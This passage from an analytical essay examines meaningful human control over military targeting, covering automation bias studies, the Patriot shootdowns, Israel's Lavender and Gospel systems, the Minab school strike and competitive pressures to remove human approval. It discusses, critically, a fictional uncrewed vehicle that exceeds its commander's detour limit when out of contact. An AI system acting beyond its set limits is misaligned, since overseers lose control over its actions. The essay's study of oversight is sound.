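Much of this can be checked by asking what a particular person could have done about a particular attack, rather than whether a system is under control. The table draws on Article 36's elements and the Delft properties.

| Condition | What an inspector could check | How a person can fail it while in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Minutes available per target, at the busiest hour as well as on average | The list grows faster than anyone can read it |
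| Independent information | Whether the person can see evidence that the recommending software did not produce | Two screens agree because the same program feeds both |
| An understanding of the system's limits | Training records, and whether the person can name cases in which the system errs | The operator knows the controls but not what the software confuses |
| Authority to refuse without penalty | How often people refuse, and what happens to them afterwards | An officer who rejects targets has to justify each refusal to a superior |
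| A working means to stop | Whether an abort order arrives in time, including under jamming | The button works only while the radio link does |
| Limits on area, duration and target type | The written limits, and whether the weapon can exceed them | The approval covers any vehicle in a province for a week |

Writers on human control discuss the authority to refuse without penalty less than any other condition for a real choice. The Delft properties include the authority to overrule a machine, but an officer who has that authority can still lose a promotion for using it. The number of refusals is also hard to interpret. If a headquarters rejects none of several thousand recommendations, either the software is extremely good or nobody is checking its recommendations.

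*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) turns conditions like these into scores. It grades control over cyber weapons on five dimensions: how well the state using the weapon can understand it, predict it, override it, intervene in time and audit its decisions afterwards. The scale for overriding sensibly gives a weapon 1 if a designated operator can abort at any time, 0.5 if the abort order depends on a channel that may be unavailable, and 0 if nobody can abort. The score for time depends on how long the state has between when it can observe an action and when the action becomes irreversible, which is more relevant than the length of the mission.

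Adding the scores is a mistake, however. Overriding has the largest of the five weights, 0.30, so if the weights add up to one, a weapon that nobody can stop could still get 0.70 by scoring perfectly on the other four. The paper also reports finding no published study from which to derive such weights. An officer who has an hour per target but no independent evidence is in much the same position as one who has neither, so it is safer to check separately whether the person meets each condition.

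Article 36 argues that a system operating over a longer period may need some capacity for timely intervention, because information about the place goes out of date. Conversely, limits on a mission's duration and area may reasonably substitute for an abort order if they are so tight that little can change.

Limits on the area and duration of a weapon's search matter to choice because a person can choose an outcome only if they can roughly foresee it. Article 36 points out that predictability depends partly on the technology but more on how it interacts with its surroundings, so in equally complex places a larger area and a longer search mean less control. The effects of an hour's search over open sea may be easier to foresee than those of ten minutes over a market. If civilian vehicles were spread evenly over the countryside, doubling the radius of a munition's search area would quadruple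 the area, and doubling the search time as well would give the munition about eight times as many chances to meet a vehicle that nobody foresaw.

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Such a weapon would be unacceptable even with an attentive commander, because nobody can make an informed choice about effects they cannot foresee. The recommendation covers how armed forces use a weapon as well as how it is designed, so the same munition might be acceptable over a desert road but not over a city.

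### The arithmetic of time

Time is the easiest condition to quantify. The average time per target is the reviewers' total working time divided by the number of targets. In a hypothetical example, two reviewers who divide a day's targets between them and each work ten hours, with no breaks or other duties, have 1,200 minutes in total.

| Targets per day | Time per target with two reviewers | Reviewers needed for 12 minutes each |
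|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 minutes | 1 |
| 100 | 12 minutes | 2 |
| 300 | 4 minutes | 6 |
| 1,000 | 72 seconds | 20 |

In 12 minutes, an officer might open the underlying images, notice that a report is three days old and phone the analyst who wrote it. In 72 seconds, the officer has time to read a summary. That may be enough for a tank that is firing in an open field on live video, but hardly for a man whom software has picked out of telephone records and who is now at home with his family. If the rules require both reviewers to examine every target independently, the 12 minutes become 6 and the 72 seconds become 36.

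Officers could spend more time on some targets than on others. With 1,000 targets, they could give 900 of them 20 seconds each, which takes five of their combined 20 hours, and spend nine minutes on each of the other 100. But someone has to choose those 100. If the software does, it determines which recommendations receive human judgement, and a wrong recommendation that it rates with high confidence gets only 20 seconds of review.

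The calculation also shows how people can lose control without anyone deciding to give it up. If the software gets faster while the number of reviewers stays the same, officers still approve every attack but have less time to review each one. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, cites earlier research for the point that time pressure can make oversight "more formal than meaningful in practice". More time is necessary for a real choice but doesn't guarantee one, because people also tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias.

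### At each strike, or earlier?

All this assumes that the choice belongs to whoever approves the strike. Many campaigners and some lawyers insist that it does. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* asks for human control over individual attacks, "not simply overall operations". Others think the important choices come earlier, when people select targets and set limits.

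In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog that does not state the Red Cross's own position, Merel Ekelhof argues for looking at earlier stages of an attack. She interviewed and talked with more than 50 practitioners of military targeting. Her example is an F-16 fighter pilot on a routine mission to bomb a military compound. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the likely harm to civilians, a recommendation on weapons and a forecast of cloud and heavy rain. The bombs use satellite signals to steer themselves to the coordinates. The pilot flies to within range, the bomb's computer suggests the best moment for release, and the pilot presses a switch.

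The pilot probably never sees the compound. The pilot also does not gather intelligence about it or weigh the legality of bombing it, because intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already done so. The pilot presses a switch when a computer indicates the moment, which looks very much like what Article 36 says is not control, although no autonomous weapon is involved. Ekelhof argues that control is distributed over many people at many stages, so the question should be whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions, not whether the pilot has meaningful control.

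Ekelhof is right that a rule about the last person to press a button could miss the people who choose the target. But her example gives only limited support to the idea that this choice can be made early, because the planners considered this particular compound and the bombs go to the coordinates they selected. When a commander sends a munition to search a valley for tanks, nobody at any stage has considered the particular vehicle it will hit, however many people share control. Ekelhof also describes missions against targets that appear at short notice, for which the pilot may receive as little information as possible and may not know the type of target. In such missions, people at the earlier stages can decide less in advance.

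#### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues in Australia take the argument for early choice further, proposing to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They base this on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and lets subordinates decide how to proceed. The machine would take the subordinate's place and act within the commander's intent. They argue that constant supervision needs a radio link that an enemy can jam, loses the speed that makes autonomy useful, and does not match how armed forces assign responsibility.

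Part of this disagreement is about terminology. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law replies that the earliest version of meaningful human control did not require physical control of the weapon, and that later work covered the wider structures through which people manage war. Article 36 likewise accepts that one attack may involve several strikes on several objects. The two sides differ mainly over how much a single human decision may cover.

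Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify the target and to cancel the attack if circumstances change. The advocacy group Article 36 concludes that a machine may not go on from one attack to the next without fresh human judgement. It fears that autonomy will broaden the meaning of "attack". If a commander may treat a month of searching across a province as one attack, a single decision that appears lawful would authorise every strike that follows. National reviews of new weapons would offer little protection, because the reviewers would be applying the same broad definition.

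Hepworth and colleagues would answer that a commander's limits prevent this, but their own story raises doubts. In it, an uncrewed ground vehicle carries a wounded soldier from a battle to a field hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and orders the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without approval. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

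The paper presents this as mission command working as it should, and for an ambulance it may be. The detour did little harm, and the vehicle could still have turned back. But the vehicle went beyond its limit when the commander could not be reached, which is when a limit on a weapon is most needed. A munition that reasoned in the same way might leave its assigned valley to follow a column of trucks, and approval would arrive after the strike. The paper's approach aims to shape how the machine decides rather than to predict what it will do, which the paper says may be impossible. A commander in that position would have trouble meeting the condition on understanding the system's limits, and the Red Cross's objection might also apply. The story is fiction and contains no attack, so it cannot show how meaningful human command would work when the machine's task is to kill.

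An earlier version of the idea is easier to check. Kate Devitt, who introduced the term in 2023, compared it to the instructions patients leave for their future medical care. As Hepworth and colleagues describe it, a commander would authorise well-bounded actions in advance for a range of scenarios. In any other scenario, there would be no authority to act.

#### A blank cheque or an empty form

A person can approve every strike without adding much judgement, as do the officer with 72 seconds per target and, in effect, the F-16 pilot. A state that insisted on such approvals could claim to have kept people in the decision while software made the real selection. These approvals may even do harm, if the planners and the officer each check targets less carefully because they rely on the other's check.

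Neither failure shows that the other side is right. In both cases, a person has a real choice if they considered the specific target, or a set of targets small enough to foresee, using evidence that still held at the time of the strike, and were free to say no. The planners of the F-16 mission had a real choice if their intelligence was recent. The commander of the valley search has one only if the limits are so tight that any tank there is almost certainly an enemy's and no bus could be mistaken for one. The officer with a thousand recommendations a day does not have a real choice, despite being in the loop.

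Early limits can also give reviewers enough time to judge each target. If commanders restrict a recommending program to a smaller area and to military vehicles, and the list falls from 1,000 targets a day to 100, the two reviewers again have 12 minutes for each target. Reviewers, in turn, catch what planners could not know, such as that a family moved into the compound that afternoon. Jamming can prevent this later review without warning, so a commander who expects jamming has to set the limits on the assumption that nobody will be able to step in.

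## How well do people judge when a machine does most of the work?

A reviewer can have enough time, good evidence and the authority to refuse, and still judge badly. Automation contributes to this by changing what people practise and pay attention to. The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied how operators run industrial plants. She observed that designers who regard operators as unreliable still leave them the tasks that the designers can't automate, and so depend on them to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

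Taking over from a machine is harder than doing the job all along. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects back and forth. Physical skills fade without use, so someone who has watched the automatic controls for years may handle the plant like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when something has gone wrong, when they need more skill than usual and a lighter workload.

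Plant operators, like the air traffic controllers in Fitts's report, need time to understand the situation before they can make good decisions. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

Monitoring a machine is also hard. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display for them, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

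Engineers install a computer because it decides faster or better than a person, and then ask a person to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because the operator cannot follow the computer's reasoning as it happens and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. She goes a little too far here, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. An officer who could never search a million satellite images can still recognize a playground in one of them, but only by looking at the image and knowing what a military compound normally looks like.

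Bainbridge worried about where such knowledge would come from, because the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would not have. She recommended that operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift or, failing that, practise on simulators. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. She argued that engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend on technology and found that the machines had become faster and more reliable but the ironies she described remained.

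### Slow to take over

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument in 1995, in an experiment on the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Participants chose routes in a navigation task under one of five arrangements. The first group worked alone. The second used an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend a decision. For the third group the system acted if the participant agreed, for the fourth it acted unless the participant vetoed it, and for the fifth it did everything by itself. Then the system failed, and everyone had to decide without it.

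Participants with low awareness of the situation took longer to decide after the automation failed. Those who had worked with full automation had taken in the facts on the screen about as well as the others, but understood less of what the facts meant. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they had stopped working the problem out and were only receiving information.

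This evidence supports giving people an active part even when the machine could manage without them, and *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels of automation for that purpose. The evidence does not prove that every crew will lose track, since the nuclear operators in Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment did not. Skilled crews may use the attention that automation frees to think about the plant.

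### Following wrong advice

In Endsley and Kiris's experiment the machine stopped working, which is hard to miss. A machine that keeps working but gives a wrong answer is a different problem. Psychologists distinguish two forms of automation bias. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong recommendation. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning. People can also show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice when they have good reason to rely on it.

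*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task. The researchers recruited about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, a team-mate, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

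Participants changed their answer after 23 per cent of recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on their background in AI, which the researchers measured through quiz questions, exposure to news and conversation about AI, and practical experience. The table gives the rates predicted by the researchers' statistical models.

| Measure of background in AI | Lowest background | Peak | Highest background |
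|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own understanding. Participants' confidence in their own ability had about as large an effect as their knowledge of AI. Those who got every practice round right changed their answer after 18 per cent of AI recommendations, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

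These differences are modest, and the right-hand column is based on few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. Also, changing an answer measures reliance on the advice, which is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. People who had guessed had little reason to keep their first answer.

#### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 civilians in the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, civilians switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and cadets in 3.9 per cent.

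Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI, the researchers estimate that civilians followed the AI 18.2 per cent of the time when it was wrong, and cadets 8.3 per cent.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. They also got only 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, while the cadets got 77 per cent. The statistical adjustment should account for some of these differences, but it cannot separate the effect of what West Point taught its cadets from the effect of whom it admits.

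Both groups appeared to reject correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That figure probably overstates their distrust of the AI. The researchers analysed about as many trials as there were easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to have included rounds in which the AI confirmed a correct first answer. A participant who kept that answer would then count as rejecting good advice.

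Algorithm aversion, or trusting software too little, can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode the system. Telling operators to distrust their software would therefore be a poor remedy for relying on it too much.

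Better software may help with automation bias less than expected. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation bias errors when the automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies.

The aircraft experiments could not measure errors of omission, because participants had no chance to correct themselves unless they received advice. They also involved single aircraft, with no superiors and no deaths. Accidents in war give a less controlled but more realistic picture.

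### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery, and the aircraft did not answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

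The British inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. It attributed the accident to a combination of causes, including overly broad criteria for classifying a missile, a probable fault in the Tornado's identification equipment, and training that taught crews to recognise generic threats but not false alarms. The crew also lacked the wider picture of the airspace because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. According to the inquiry, if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

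The US Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. That approach makes sense against a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Even if the system misclassified aircraft very rarely, it was likely to hit a friendly one eventually. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

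John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for the US Army for decades, studied the human side of the accidents. He concluded that the army had automated the system without thinking through what the crew would still have to do, and had then drilled inexperienced soldiers in routines instead of building the expertise they needed. He thinks people are poorly suited to watching a machine for long periods and intervening at the critical moment. Horowitz and Kahn, who draw on his work, describe "a complicated cascade of simultaneous human and machine failures". They say it began with an error in the automated aid, and that the organisation's habit of defaulting to automatic settings made it worse.

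Automation bias explains only part of this. The Tornado's crew had one way to contradict the battery's screen, a signal that never came, and the soldiers believed they would die if they waited. More scepticism would have helped only if the soldiers had also had another source of information. Hawley's explanation fits better because it covers the army's earlier decisions about how to train crews and which settings to use.

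### Lavender and Gospel

The Patriot crew had a minute to decide because something seemed to be flying at them. In Gaza, most of the people and buildings on Israel's target lists posed no threat to the officer reviewing them, but reviews were reportedly short because there were so many targets. Israel's army used two decision-support systems there after October 2023. Gospel recommended buildings and other structures to target, and Lavender identified people it rated as likely members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

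In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the news site Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that the Lavender system had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army had checked a sample and found that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

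If both figures were right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were there by mistake, and checking the target's sex would have removed hardly any of the men listed wrongly. An officer who checked only that would have been in the loop for every strike without checking whether the target was a fighter.

The army denied the account, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal requirements. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues also consider the reports that only seconds were spent on each target "likely incorrect", and attribute the results to the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

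Their version changes who is to blame but doesn't make the system safer. More reviewers would have helped if officers had only seconds to review each strike. But if commanders had decided that a weak indication of membership was enough, an officer with an hour could have followed the rules and approved the same strike. No public evidence shows which account is right, and both may be true of different units or months.

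### Maven and the school in Minab

The evidence from the war between the United States and Iran is better documented, though much of it is still secret. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation anonymously described its findings to Bloomberg, and the Los Angeles Times published Bloomberg's account as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

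The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls and entrances separated it from the compound, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. One American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a military facility.

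Planners at Central Command, which ran the attack, fed the site into the Maven Smart System together with other potential targets. Maven, made by Palantir, combines more than 150 sources of data and helps staff to choose targets and coordinate strikes. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in an American army corps had earlier used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq War. In past conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, but before the attack on Iran they did much of this work in minutes. The school was among the recommended targets for the first day, when American forces hit more than 1,000 targets.

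The officials said some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI. These staff expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials did not know why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

The Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm might have caught the error, but nobody from them reviewed the site. This was partly because the Pentagon had cut the teams by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team from ten people to one, and partly because planners had decided not to involve them. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised questions about the school.

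No official has said that AI chose to attack the school in Minab. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express) notes this and cites Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, who said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. His view is reasonable if "semi-autonomous" has its American meaning, because the missiles flew to a target that people had approved but were mistaken about.

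If the officials' account is accurate, Minab was mainly an error of omission, which the aircraft experiments could not test. People took the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound. Minab also differs from the automation bias seen in laboratories, where someone sees contrary evidence and ignores it. The contrary evidence about Minab was in another database and in satellite images that anyone could buy. A reviewer could have found it by searching, but the pace of the operation discouraged that.

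A UN fact-finding mission judged the case more severely, concluding that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. On this view, relying on software does not excuse the failure, because the people who plan the attack have the duty to verify the target.

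The Pentagon's own report on the strike could settle some of these points. Officials told Bloomberg that it had been almost complete for months. In October 2026, The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that advisers to the defence secretary wanted to keep it back until after the elections at the earliest. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to send the report to a House committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon maintains that the investigation is still going on, which could delay the start of those 30 days.

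### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The most encouraging figures are for training. The cadets followed wrong advice about ten percentage points less often than comparable civilians, though nobody knows how much of that gap training produced. The type of training probably matters. Bainbridge thought that people remember little from classroom teaching without practical exercises, and that they can learn fast and accurate reactions only on a realistic simulator. Operators can't use a simulator to rehearse a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted them to practise general problem-solving strategies as well as particular drills. Hawley's findings on Patriot are consistent with her view.

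Telling people how reliable a system is does not always change how much they rely on it. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. For the young civilians, the figures were almost the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Among all 9,000 participants in the earlier experiment, the label made a difference of less than two percentage points. These labels described the adviser as a whole, whereas staff at Minab needed a warning about a single record, such as the date somebody last checked it against a new image.

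Designers can also require reviewers to commit to a judgement before they see the recommendation. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, the most effective designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. The aircraft experiments suggest that committing first is not enough. Every participant answered before receiving advice, and the civilians still made errors by following the AI almost one time in five. Since no group saw the advice first, the experiments cannot show how much worse people would have done without this step.

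Independent judgement also takes time. Bainbridge described a 1980 study in which a system performed worse with computer advice, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. An army that asks reviewers to judge each target for themselves has to give them fewer targets, or they will start to skip that judgement.

There is little direct evidence on how much it would help to give each reviewer fewer cases. In the 9,000-person experiment, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave people less time but also hid more of the aircraft, so the figure does not isolate the effect of time, and it measures reliance rather than error.

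After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. They could well have helped at Minab, if the software had access to the analyst's note or to recent images. They also give staff more reason to expect a warning whenever something is wrong, and so to stop looking when none appears.

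An army could find out whether its reviewers still check targets by mixing a few it knows to be wrong into the daily list and counting how many get through before it removes them. Airports test luggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons into the X-rays of ordinary bags. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it, so the false targets would have to be rare and the army would have to reveal them soon afterwards. The count would show commanders how often their own reviewers catch mistakes under their actual workload, a measurement missing from both the Patriot inquiries and the leaks about Minab.

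## Why might military competition push people out of the loop?

An army might test its reviewers, find that they catch most of the bad targets, and still take the decision away from them because waiting for approval was losing it battles. Four pressures could lead an army to do this. A side that waits for approval acts later than one that doesn't. People cannot approve a weapon's targets if it has no radio link. An army may own far more weapons than it has people to operate them. And each side prepares for what it thinks the other will do. Some of these pressures would exist even if no rival ever took people out of the loop, though politicians and journalists tend to call all of this an arms race.

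### Speed

Suppose two artillery batteries detect each other at the same moment. One fires as soon as its software works out the other's position. The other waits 20 seconds for an officer to confirm the target, and shells may land on it before the officer answers. The second battery could lose this way even if its officer has better judgment than the software.

The time a person takes to approve an attack matters more when the other steps are faster. If staff need 60 minutes to find and identify a target and an officer needs 5 minutes to approve the attack, approval takes up about 8 per cent of the total, and removing it would save little time. If software cuts the 60 minutes to 1, approval takes up more than 80 per cent. An army can therefore automate the earlier steps, intending to keep the officer, and then find that the officer has become the main cause of delay.

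Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, warned of an "arms race in speed" in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He borrowed the idea from biology, where predators and prey can both evolve to run faster without either gaining on the other. Given the limits of AI at the time, he thought people and machines would make the best decisions together, so an army that removed people to gain speed would be accepting worse decisions. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, raised the same problem in 2016 when he asked how the United States would respond if its competitors built "Terminators" that made bad decisions faster.

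In missile defence, people have already handed individual decisions to machines because there is too little time to make them. Warships have had automatic modes for shooting down incoming missiles since at least the 1980s, as Scharre told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025. The crew have only seconds because the missile is fast, no matter how long the enemy took to decide to launch it. Scharre expects machines to control more of the fighting over several decades, until swarms of drones fight along a whole front and people can only give general directions, like coaches on the sidelines. The pressure to hand over decisions would then come from the speed of the enemy's decisions.

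The need for speed is a much weaker reason to remove human approval when the target is a building, because it won't move while someone decides. But commanders may want to hit a thousand buildings before the enemy can react, as American forces did on the first day of the war with Iran, and then the time spent on each decision matters again.

### Jamming

Most uncrewed weapons need a continuous link to an operator, who flies them, identifies targets and fires. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls this "tether" these weapons' one critical weakness. An enemy can cut the link with electronic warfare, and hills, distance or the curvature of the Earth can also break it.

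When the link fails, a drone can abort its attack, carry on to a target a person has already chosen, or look for its own target. Terminal guidance lets it carry on to the chosen target, which keeps a human in the loop, but the operator needs a clear picture for long enough to choose. If jamming begins several kilometres before the target, the drone must select its own target or be wasted. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which a jammer cannot block, but the cable limits their range.

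Military competition can push an army to adopt autonomous drones even if it doesn't believe that software judges better than people. An autonomous drone only has to be more useful than one that crashes when jammed. A side that jams successfully therefore gives its enemy a reason to build weapons that nobody can call off, even if the jamming side has no autonomous weapons itself.

### Numbers

According to CSIS, it typically takes three to six people to carry out a strike with a single first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies by watching video from its camera. Besides the pilot, an operator watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the payload, and a commander decides on the attack. At that rate, a hundred strikes at once would take 300 to 600 people.

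Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, wants far more drones than that. In October 2026 he spoke of "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year" and millions in later years, according to Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026). Most would be in storage at any given moment, so the shortage of operators depends on how many drones fly at once rather than how many an army owns.

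The decision to attack is only one of the jobs on CSIS's list. If software flew the drone and watched the feeds, the crew would shrink, but a person could still approve each attack. The commander would then be the bottleneck. If ten drones reached their targets together and one commander took 30 seconds to approve each attack, the last drone would wait five minutes. Adding commanders would solve this, but an army that bought drones to use fewer people may not want to add them.

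It is even harder for a person to approve each attack when drones operate as a swarm. Scharre distinguishes 10,000 drones that each find their own target from 10,000 that work together. Armies use squads, companies and battalions because no commander could give orders directly to 10,000 soldiers, but software might coordinate that many drones. Each drone's choice of target would then depend on what the others are doing, so approving attacks one at a time could disrupt the coordination that makes a swarm useful. A commander could still decide where and when to release the swarm, but would not be in the loop for individual attacks.

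### Expectation

A state may also remove human approval because it expects a rival to do so. It can't easily wait to find out what the rival does, because collecting data, testing software and training troops all take time. It also can't easily check. Scharre points out that a government can count a rival's aircraft and tanks but has no comparable way to judge its algorithms. Whether a weapon waits for approval may depend on a single setting that satellite images can't show.

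Political scientists call this kind of trap a security dilemma. When one state acts to make itself safer, it makes others less safe, and they respond. Scharre's historical example is poison gas. Fears about French work on gas helped lead Germany to develop its own in the First World War. Gas increased soldiers' suffering on both sides and gave neither a significant advantage.

Planners can expect more of a rival's weapons than the evidence supports. The CSIS paper states that no one has yet fielded complete autonomy on board a drone, though Russia has come closest. A few pages later it urges the United States to start experimenting because Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". The two statements may use different definitions of autonomy, but a planner who remembered only the second would prepare for a stronger rival than the first describes.

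Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy for the Pentagon, now called the Department of War (2026), uses competition as a reason to accept more risk from AI. It describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI systems don't quite do what people intend. "Speed" here mostly refers to how fast the military adopts new AI, and the strategy does not order anyone to remove human approval.

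### Which pressures need a rival?

All four pressures assume that there is someone to fight. They differ in whether that enemy also has to be automating its own decisions.

| Pressure | What causes it | Does it need a rival that is also automating? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Something acts before a person can approve a response | No for defence against fast missiles, yes for a contest in faster decisions |
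| Jamming | An enemy, the terrain or distance cuts the link | No |
| Numbers | More weapons are active than people can handle | No |
| Expectation | A state believes that its rival is removing approval, or soon will | It needs the belief, whether or not the belief is true |

An army would have reasons to automate even if it were fighting guerrillas with a few jammers and no drones. Competition strengthens those reasons, because an army facing an enemy with many drones has more reason to buy both jammers and drones. Even if two rivals came to trust each other completely, only some of the pressure would go away, because each would still expect to fight other enemies under jamming and with too few operators.

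### A game between two states

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates how speed and expectation can work together. Two states each choose whether to keep or remove human approval of attacks. G is the gain from being faster than the other side, L is the loss from being slower, and a is the expected harm from accidents. If both states keep approval, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one removes it, that state gets 3 + G − a and the other gets 3 − L. If both remove it, each gets 3 − a, without G, because neither is faster than the other.

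Let G be 1 and L be 2. The outcome then depends on a:

| Cost of accidents (a) | Both keep approval | One removes it | Both remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 each | 3.5 for the remover, 1 for the other | 2.5 each |
| 1.5 | 3 each | 2.5 for the remover, 1 for the other | 1.5 each |
| 3 | 3 each | 1 for the remover, 1 for the other | 0 each |

With a = 0.5, each state does better by removing approval whatever its rival does. Removing it yields 3.5 instead of 3 if the rival keeps approval, and 2.5 instead of 1 if the rival removes it. So both states remove approval and get 2.5 each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept it. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise of restraint would not help unless something punished the state that broke it.

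With a = 3, the harm from accidents outweighs any gain from speed. A state that removed human approval would get 1 instead of 3 if its rival kept it, and 0 instead of 1 if its rival had removed it too. Both states therefore keep it, even without trust or a treaty.

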